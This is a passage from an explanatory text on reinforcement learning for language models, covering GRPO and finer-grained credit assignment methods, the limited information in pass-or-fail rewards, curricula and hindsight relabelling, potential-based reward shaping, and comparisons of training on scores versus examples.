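For a language model, a critic is expensive. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that one of comparable size to the policy takes a lot of memory and makes training less stable. Many developers therefore use **group relative policy optimization** (GRPO), which has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is

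A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's number.

Comparing attempts sorts out some of the credit. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, its tokens get +1.73 from each of the two successes and −0.58 from each of the six failures, which add up to zero. If the two successes and only two of the failures share an opening, its tokens get a net +2.31. The comparison is limited, however, because a group of eight is small and most long passages of text occur in only one attempt.

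Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each problem gets. For the problems solved 90% and 1% of the time in the last section, the average updates were 0.09 and 0.0099. In very large groups, GRPO would change these to about 0.30 and 0.10, so the easy problem's update would be about three times as large as the hard problem's, rather than nine times. With only eight attempts, the hard problem would usually produce no successes, so all the scores would be equal and the group would provide no learning signal.

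The group mean corresponds to the 0.4 in the factory example. It estimates the chance of success at the start and doesn't change as the attempt goes well or badly. Tan and colleagues call this a misaligned baseline, because a model that has already found the right web page should be judged against a higher expectation than one that has just begun.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes. A simple maths answer takes about 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. Agents that browse the web or write software often take 10 to 100 turns and use more than 100,000 tokens in total. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and fails the task, dozens of sensible later actions get the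 same penalty as the mistake.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

Some methods start from the outcome and look back. In Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), *Would I have gotten that reward?*, an action's contribution depends on whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), gives an action a the weight

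w = p(a | s, reward) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is the policy's usual probability of taking action a in situation s, and p(a | s, reward) is the probability that the agent took it, given that the reward followed.

For the factory order, 60% of orders arrive on time after the queue decision. The controller lets the other job go first half the time overall, but in only a quarter of the on-time orders. The weight for that decision is therefore 0.25 / 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the weight for holding the order's place is +0.5. The harmful decision gets negative credit even when the order arrives on time. Multiplying −0.5 by the average reward of 0.6 gives −0.3, the same advantage as before. The color of the packing tape is as common among on-time orders as among all orders, so its weight is 0, whereas whole-episode credit would have given it +0.6 on this order.

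COCOA builds on an earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, which estimates how likely an action was from the later situation rather than from the reward. That works badly when the situation is described in too much detail. Suppose the final record includes a note about the delay in the queue. The note shows that the controller let the other job go first, so the probability of that action becomes 1 and the weight becomes 1 / 0.5 − 1 = +1. The credit is positive again, even though the decision was harmful. COCOA avoids this by conditioning on the reward or on features relevant to it. The learner still has to estimate these probabilities from data and can get them wrong.

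Events outside the agent's control also add noise. If a storm closes the roads, orders will be late whatever the controller did. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets the baseline depend on events that come after the action, such as the storm, so the learner compares the result with what other actions would have earned in the same storm. The average update stays correct as long as the later information given to the baseline doesn't reveal which action the agent took.

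Sometimes developers can actually run the alternative. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for language models that work together. In one arrangement, a "thinker" assists a "solver", and the solver also tries the problem alone. The thinker's credit is the difference between the two rewards, so it gets none if the solver succeeds either way.

For a single agent, the equivalent is to return to an earlier situation and try a different action. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that the situation is the same and everything afterward follows the same rules. This is practical in a simulator, but a factory can't be returned to an earlier state. Even for a language model, feeding the same text back in doesn't restore the web pages or files that the agent has changed.

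Without such a restart, the records may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this abstractly, and a factory example can illustrate it. A gauge shows green half the time and red the other half. An operator runs a machine fast on green and slow on red, and every order arrives on time. The log lists the speeds and deliveries but not the gauge readings. Perhaps running fast always works and running slow works only on red, which would make fast better by 0.5 on average. Or perhaps running slow always works and running fast works only on green, which would make fast worse by 0.5 on average. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no calculation from the log can determine which is true.

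### Checking the steps

A verifier can also score each step, giving **process rewards**, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 58, then 340 + 58 = 398. An outcome reward treats the whole attempt as a failure, but a step-by-step verifier can accept the first and last lines, which are correct arithmetic, and reject the second.

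However, a step's correctness differs from its contribution. A true statement may do nothing to solve the problem, and a failed experiment may give an agent the information it needs to find a bug. A process reward can instead estimate how much a step changed the chance of success, which makes it another form of the value function.

Developers can estimate that chance directly by pausing an attempt after each step and letting the model finish it several times. With ten continuations from each point, a fall in the true chance from 0.6 to 0.3 would look like a rise about one time in twenty. Even at that accuracy, a 50-step attempt would need 500 extra runs. A separate process reward model, once trained, avoids these runs, but Tan and colleagues warn that it relies on costly human annotation, picks up noise and may not work well on unfamiliar tasks.

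Agents can also judge their own steps. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a short assessment of its progress before every action. Each positive assessment adds 0.1 to the final reward, and each negative one subtracts 0.1. GRPO is then applied to the total, so all the tokens in an attempt still share one advantage. The assessments help distinguish between attempts that ended with the same result.

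They tested it on ALFWorld, where an agent does simulated household chores through text commands. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from 86.7% with ordinary GRPO to 96.9%. When the model wrote the assessments but wasn't rewarded for them, the rate was 91.4%, so almost half of the gain came from the model reading its own notes. Wang and colleagues phase in the extra reward only after the model has practiced judging, because early misjudgments would steer training. They phase it out near the end so that the real reward decides the final policy.

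Zhang classifies critics, process reward models and judges as proxies for an action's effect unless someone has checked them against real continuations or interventions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) raise a related concern in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks. If researchers use the same idea of progress to train and evaluate an agent, a mistake in that idea could raise the agent's scores without improving the agent.

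### Results on long tasks

In 2026, several groups tried assigning credit more finely on long tasks. Tan and colleagues adapted hindsight credit to language models. They put the successful outcome into the prompt and computed how likely the model would then be to write the action it took, which avoided training a separate model for the hindsight probabilities. Actions that scored well relative to the episode's average got extra credit on top of GRPO's. With Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, where an agent searches for and buys a product that fits a request.

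The ALFWorld gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and reached 83.6%, six points higher than Tan and colleagues reported for GRPO.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, point out that the theory divides an action's hindsight probability by its original probability, but Tan and colleagues' calculation divides it by an average over the episode. An obvious action, such as opening the only door, can then score highly even though knowing the outcome made it no more likely. *RELACE* instead computes the action's likelihood both with and without knowledge of the outcome. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop, about nine and eleven points above the published results for Tan and colleagues' method. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring relevance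 in retrospect, not causal contribution.

Both methods also discard any negative correction within a successful episode. This protects good actions from noisy estimates, but it defeats much of the purpose of stepwise credit. If the factory had used this rule, letting the other job go first would have kept its positive credit because the order arrived on time.

The limits of stepwise credit show up clearly in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It uses step-level credit from an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds moments in different attempts when the agent saw the same thing and compares the returns that followed. The paper mixes this with GRPO's whole-episode credit in various proportions. Success rates on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

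| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole-episode only | 85.94% |
| Step-level only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.05% |
| Mixture that varies by step | 96.88% |
| Same varying weights, shuffled among steps | 88.54% |

Step-level credit alone did slightly worse than whole-episode credit. One reason is that the comparison groups are small, so an action tried once and followed by a lucky success can look excellent. Another is that the same observation can follow different histories. For example, two agents may both be looking at a closed fridge when only one is carrying the food it needs to cool. Whole-episode credit has neither problem, but it doesn't distinguish between steps. Combining the two kinds of credit partly offsets the errors of each.

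The varying mixture gives step-level credit more weight where the model assigned its own response a lower probability. The shuffled control suggests that it matters where this extra weight goes, but the 96.88% result comes from the best checkpoint of one training run, so part of its 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture could be chance.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer searches. When the record of a task gets too long, the agent summarizes it and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. Cited turns get extra credit if the attempt succeeds. Because an agent could cite everything, the method compares attempts at the same question. A turn cited in at least two successes and no failures gets the largest bonus, while a turn cited in both successes and failures loses its bonus. A turn cited in at least two failures and no successes gets a heavier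 penalty.

They compared this with GRPO, GiGPO and SUPO. SUPO uses summaries but gives every turn the same credit. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that take several searches to answer, and GAIA consists of research tasks that need web browsing and other tools. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B | GAIA, Gemma4-E4B |
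|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8 | 3.6 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 |
| GiGPO | 38.2 | 26.1 | 13.3 |
| SUPO | 36.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 | 39.2 |

Self-Credit beat GRPO by about 13 points at both sizes on BrowseComp-Plus. SUPO's results suggest that about four of those points come from summaries and about nine from the change in credit. The test set has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, but the gap is much larger than that and each result is an average of three runs.

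GiGPO's step-level credit helped the larger model on BrowseComp-Plus but made little difference to the smaller one. On GAIA, it left the model scoring ten points lower than before training.

Self-Credit also depended on its heavier penalty for turns cited only in failures. When Yin and colleagues removed that penalty, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 34.9% for the larger model and 26.5% for the smaller one, both below SUPO's scores with uniform credit. The smaller model had learned to keep searching without settling on an answer, probably because cited turns earned a bonus.

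## How much does one score teach, and what happens when success is rare?

Credit assignment divides a score among the actions that led to it, but it can't add information the score lacks. A pass-or-fail result contains little information at best, and almost none when nearly every attempt fails. A **sparse reward** is one that is zero except on rare events, such as final success.

### Bits per attempt

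Information is usually measured in bits. Learning that an event happened gives −log₂ p bits, where p is the event's probability beforehand. A fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, an event with a 1% chance gives 6.64 bits, and an event that was certain gives none.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the result of one attempt gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 1%, a success gives 6.64 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts on average. A failure gives just 0.0145 bits because it was nearly certain. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits per attempt. This average, H(p), peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%, so a pass-or-fail result can't average more than 1 bit, however many tokens the attempt took.

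| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the right answer | Groups of eight attempts with identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 99% |

The third column applies to problems with a single right answer. A model learns more from seeing that answer when it thought the answer was unlikely, so as success becomes rarer, labels become more informative and scores become less informative.

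The last column matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts fail in 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of groups, so the model needs 13 groups on average, or about 100 attempts, to get a group with a success.

A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests this on a toy problem in which a small neural network has to memorize one number out of N. When the training data included the number, the network needed two episodes for any N. When it was told only whether its guess was right, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The post attributes the gap at N = 100 to the network getting 6.6 bits per episode in the first case and 1 bit in the second, but at one bit per guess, seven guesses would be enough. A guess with a 1% chance of being right gives only 0.08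 bits. Random guessing would take 100 tries on average, which is much closer to the 129 episodes the network needed.

### Bits per token

A language model also has to write a whole answer before it gets a score. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gains per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

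A model can gain at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token, which is what it takes to specify one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already knows how common each token is gains about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that seeing it gives about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. He is a little surprised that this also comes to 3 bits per token.

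In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a math competition, and a later version used about 23,000. That is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, or at least 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote around a million tokens per attempt, which would be less than one bit per million tokens, or at least 3 million times less than 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* similarly estimates a factor of about 1,000 for attempts of a few thousand tokens.

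Even these figures overstate the information reinforcement learning provides, because they assume a full bit per attempt. The information per unit of computing depends on both the number of attempts it allows and the information each one provides. At a 1% success rate, a 10,000-token attempt provides 0.08 bits, so the gap with pretraining grows from a factor of 30,000 to about 370,000.

Most of the training may also happen at low success rates. If every tenfold rise in a model's success rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model that improves from one success in 100,000 to one in ten goes through four such rises, and during the first three, each attempt gives less than a tenth of a bit of information. Starting from a model that already succeeds fairly often avoids that part of the training. Ord notes that the information per attempt falls again as the success rate nears 100%,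 which could make it slow to turn a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one.

Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Some information is also more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. Partial credit could also give more than one bit per attempt. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory give 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

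Ord still expects the difference to have practical effects, mainly on the breadth of models' abilities. Pretraining teaches a model about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other subjects that its developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond human ability at one task, but earlier systems trained this way were narrow. DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn. Ord hypothesizes that as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, models will keep improving at the tasks their developers choose but will improve less at others.

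### Why a few bits might be enough

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model a great deal in a few hundred updates, even though it provides so little information. One hypothesis is that this information is more useful because it concerns only success at the task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a proof is valid or a program runs.

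This hypothesis also depends on where the model starts. Pretraining has already taught it language, arithmetic and some idea of how people solve problems, so a small change may be enough for it to solve problems reliably. A randomly initialized network would need far more information than pass-or-fail scores could supply, so reinforcement learning couldn't realistically teach it English.

Experiments with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) give this idea some support. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest version of LoRA adds about 3 million numbers to this model, more than enough to store that information, and training only those worked as well as training all 8 billion weights.

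Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a handful of numbers that control how fixed random matrices adjust the model's weights. With 13 trainable numbers, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached 83%.

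Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the scores could have provided up to 90,000 bits, one for each attempt. The change that made the model better at these problems was therefore far smaller than even this low limit on what reinforcement learning could teach.

The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues give the model's GSM8K accuracy before training as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their table of results, where the untrained scores come from another group. If the higher figure is right, training added only about three points. The gains on harder tests are clearer. Training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%.

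Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mostly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their results with other models fit this. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All their experiments were on maths, so the same may not hold for science or creative writing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compress a trained model's update to as little as one number, and from this derives mathematical guarantees about how well the training carries over to new problems.

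Counting bits per token can also mislead. As we saw with rejection sampling, fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers can produce the same update as a policy gradient, even though the loss covers every token and so seems to provide far more information than a single score. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no outside information about how to solve the problem. Morris and colleagues point out that without the reward, the model can learn nothing useful about the task from such samples. A human-written solution, however, can include steps the model would never have produced.

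### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides accept that a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, and the hypothesis about targeted bits also implies that gains should be concentrated on the trained tasks. They disagree about why the gains are narrow. If the cause is scarce information, the gains should stay narrow even when developers train on many kinds of task, but if the cause is only that the scores cover few tasks, the gains should broaden as developers add tasks.

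Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many. Both copies would get the same total number of attempts, with success rates and attempt lengths matched so that each receives about the same number of bits. The developers would then test both copies on tasks that neither had practiced. Comparing released models is a weaker test, because companies often choose to train on the same skills that popular benchmarks measure.

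Another test would keep the tasks the same and vary how much information each score carries. A checker could grade attempts from 0 to 10 in one run and only pass or fail them in another. If information is the bottleneck, the model should learn considerably faster in the graded run, provided the grades track real progress. A third test would apply the same reinforcement learning to earlier and later versions of a model from one pretraining run. If a few bits are enough because a model is already close, the earlier versions should need many more bits, not just more attempts, to improve by the same amount.

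### Starting nearer to success

On either view, a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn much from its scores. Suppose the factory's controller has to switch a machine over to a new product. This takes five steps, with four possible actions at each. One wrong action ends the attempt, and the controller earns a score of 1 only if it gets all five right. A controller that acts at random succeeds on average once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. After a thousand attempts, there is still a 38% chance that it has never succeeded.

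One remedy is to train the controller first on recorded demonstrations by an engineer. If it then gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of attempts, and each attempt gives about 0.91 bits instead of 0.011. The recordings only have to make success common enough for reinforcement learning to improve the controller further. They don't have to cover every mistake, unlike the recordings for the car trained only on good driving.

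In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1997) observes that people rarely try to learn a task from scratch, because they pick up strategies from instructions or watching others. He studies how demonstrations can set a reinforcement learner's initial value estimates or policy. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do much the same for a language model, on a much larger scale.

Developers can also start with easier tasks and move on to harder ones, an approach called a **curriculum**. An engineer could complete the first four steps of the changeover and leave the last one to the controller, which would get it right one time in four by chance. Once the controller gets that step right 90% of the time, the engineer leaves it the last two, and at first it succeeds in 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 23% of attempts. If the engineer keeps working backward this way, the success rate at the start of a stage never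 falls below 0.25 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 16%, compared with about one in a thousand if the controller had to start with all five steps.

Tasks are most informative when a model solves them about half the time, so a good curriculum has to make the tasks harder as the model improves. In games such as Go, playing against an equally strong copy raises the difficulty automatically. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) addresses the same problem more broadly, by designing agents around what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain.

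A curriculum needs easier versions of the task that teach something relevant to the full version. An engineer can set up a machine partway through a changeover, but it is harder to think of an easy version of "keep customers happy."

### Learning from what a failure did achieve

Suppose the controller is asked to make a 40 mm part and makes a 37 mm one. A pass-or-fail reward counts this as a failure. But the same actions would have succeeded if the goal had been 37 mm, so the learner can store the attempt a second time with 37 mm as the goal and a reward of 1. Researchers call this relabelling **hindsight experience replay**.

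For this to work, the policy must take the goal as an input. The controller then learns which actions produce a 37 mm part, which produce a 43 mm part, and so on. If the actions vary smoothly with the length, it may learn to make a 40 mm part before it has made one.

The gain in information can be large. If a hundred lengths are equally likely, learning the part's length gives 6.6 bits, while learning only whether it was 40 mm gives 0.08 bits. The controller could already measure the part, but the reward didn't use that measurement.

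Relabelling suits only tasks where the learner can identify which goal an attempt reached and recompute the reward for that goal. If a model answers 398 when asked for 17 × 24, its answer is right for some other question, but its working isn't a sound way to answer that other question. Chance can also mislead the learner. If the part came out at 37 mm because a tool slipped, relabelling rewards the controller for actions that would rarely produce 37 mm again.

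### A bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding progress gives the learner information before it reaches the goal. The feedback can also be text. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains one model to write prompts for another, giving the first model written critiques of earlier failures as well as scores. The paper reports that training converged in less than half the steps. It attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, which it assumes but does not measure.

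Adding rewards for progress is known as **reward shaping**, a term from behavioral psychology. It can easily go wrong. In the blog post about memorizing a number, the author also tried rewarding guesses for being close. The network then needed 7,004 episodes for N = 10, compared with 19 with the pass-or-fail reward, and for larger N it hadn't learned the number after 10,000. The author thinks the network got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit, but poor settings could also explain the result, which comes from one toy task.

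In the best-known case, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. This is hard to learn from a reward at the goal alone, because an agent that keeps falling over never gets there. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

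Suppose the agent earned 1 point for every meter it moved closer to a goal 1,000 meters away and lost nothing for moving farther away. If it rode in a circle with a radius of 20 meters, it would get about 40 meters closer on one half of each lap and lose that distance on the other half, earning about 40 points per lap. After 25 laps it would have earned about as many points as by riding straight to the goal, and it could earn more by continuing to circle.

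Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions. Moving left earns −1 and moving back earns −1 + 3 = 2, for a total of +1, so without discounting, the agent does best by going back and forth forever.

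If the designer also subtracts an extra 3 for each move left, the problem disappears. The round trip now earns −4 + 2 = −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus. Moving right still earns more than moving left, so the agent still gets guidance about direction.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Klassen's slides present a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that generalizes this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a hill. A walker who returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever route they took. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

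F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it.

We can see why by adding up the extra rewards. Take an episode that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to the end state s₃. With discounting, the extra rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁) cancel, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂). This leaves

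γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so every episode from s₀ has a return lower by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The same cancellation works from any later state, so the actions there also keep their ranking. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the leftover term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

Klassen adds that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that comes close to the best return with shaping therefore also comes close without it. This is useful because training in practice rarely finds the best policy.

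Without the γ in the formula, an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer leaves it out, so the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that moves from potential 0 to potential 3 and back receives +3 at once and −3 a step later, which is discounted to −2.7, so it gains 0.3 on every round trip. With the γ included, it receives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the way up and −3, discounted to −2.7, on the way back, for a total of zero.

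The end state also needs care. In the changeover, the designer could set Φ to 0.2 for every step completed so far, and to zero once the attempt is over, whether it succeeded or failed. With γ = 1, the combined rewards are:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps right | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong at step 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | | 0 |
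| Wrong at step 1 | 0 | | | | | 0 |

The controller earns some reward for its first correct step but loses it if the attempt fails. If failed attempts kept their potential, a policy that always failed after three correct steps would earn 0.6, while a policy that completed the changeover half the time and otherwise failed at the first step would earn only 0.5.

Ng and colleagues also show that any other form of extra reward for moving between states may change the best policy, so a designer can't safely use one without knowing more about the environment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless because it doesn't affect how policies compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

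### What a good potential does

The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones, so the designer still has to find one that helps. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is the value function of the best policy. The best action in each state would then earn 0 on average and every other action would earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Anyone who knew that function would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate can still help.

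Ng and colleagues used such estimates in a grid world where an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner, and each move goes as intended 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent also had to collect four flags in order, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole journey.

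With a potential Φ, the agent's total reward for a move is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This is the temporal-difference error from the last section, with the designer's guess Φ in place of the learned value function V. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learners that estimate the value of each action, adding these rewards leads to the same updates as starting with suitably different value estimates. This kind of shaping therefore gives the agent prior knowledge from the designer, and how much it helps depends on how good that knowledge is.

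The benefit of potential-based shaping may be small on a complicated system. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. But its results depended much less on how large the designer made the rewards, which could save time on tuning.

The cancellation that makes the theorem true also removes the benefit of shaping for language models trained by comparing whole attempts. All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes that change. Eight failures still have equal returns and provide no training signal. A potential can help a method that credits each step separately, as some of the methods in the last section do.

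A policy can learn from such a group only if the reward ranks some failures above others, for example by the share of tests a program passes. This partial credit can change which policy scores best. Suppose one policy always writes programs that pass nine tests out of ten, while another writes perfect programs 80% of the time and programs that pass no tests the rest of the time. With partial credit, the first averages 0.9 and the second 0.8. If only fully working programs earn credit, the first averages 0 and the second still averages 0.8.

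## Do models trained on scores turn out differently from models trained on examples?

A developer who has example answers and a way to score new ones can train a model on either the examples or the scores. Both methods can raise accuracy on the trained task. The clearest differences appear when researchers change the task slightly or test abilities that the training didn't involve.

### A card game with new rules

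Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained on compass commands such as "northeast" and tested on commands such as "slightly right". Other tests kept the rules but switched from black cards to red ones, or from New York to other cities.

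Training began with fine-tuning on examples, then continued from that checkpoint with either more examples or reinforcement learning. The card figures are percentages of hands solved, and the command figures are percentages of correct steps.

| What changed in the test | Before | After more examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
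| Commands (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Commands (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on every changed test, while training on more examples made it worse on all of them. But the gains with new card values were small, and they depended on a checker that gave the model feedback and let it try again. In a separate comparison on the text version, the gain was about half a point with one check per hand and six points with up to ten.

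Reinforcement learning also needed the first round of training on examples. Without that round, the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no usable reward, and none of the runs improved. Reinforcement learning could not repair a checkpoint that had already been trained too long on one rule.

### Instructions that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After fine-tuning on answers alone, both models solved more than 90% of the puzzles when the commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right", but none when the prompt renamed the commands.

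To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake test where the prompt asked for renamed commands but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The models scored 93% and 90%, so they could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions. This makes sense because the instructions were identical in every training example, so using them didn't improve the models' predictions.

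Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words as commands, and the values of the face cards varied across the card examples. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with ones that included written reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent, with Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training | Sokoban, commands renamed as arbitrary symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
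|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Varied instructions | 84 / 85 | 9 / 12 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| Reasoning | 22 / 21 | 28 / 24 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| Varied instructions and reasoning | 100 / 99 | 40 / 30 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55 / 10 | 10 / 2 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

Varied instructions solved the problem of renamed commands, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles and unfamiliar numbers. With both, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in every comparison in the table except Llama's five-card hands.

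So training on examples doesn't have to produce a model that only memorizes. But developers may still need reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The comparison on Sokoban is also weak for Llama, which after reinforcement learning solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had practised on. For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes an explanation based on the data, and suggests filtering the examples to narrow the gap.

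Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models' answers followed the prompt's instructions. The rate started high and fell quickly during fine-tuning on bare answers. The models could follow new instructions before fine-tuning and then lost that ability, so their apparent failure to generalize is partly forgetting.

### How far the model moves

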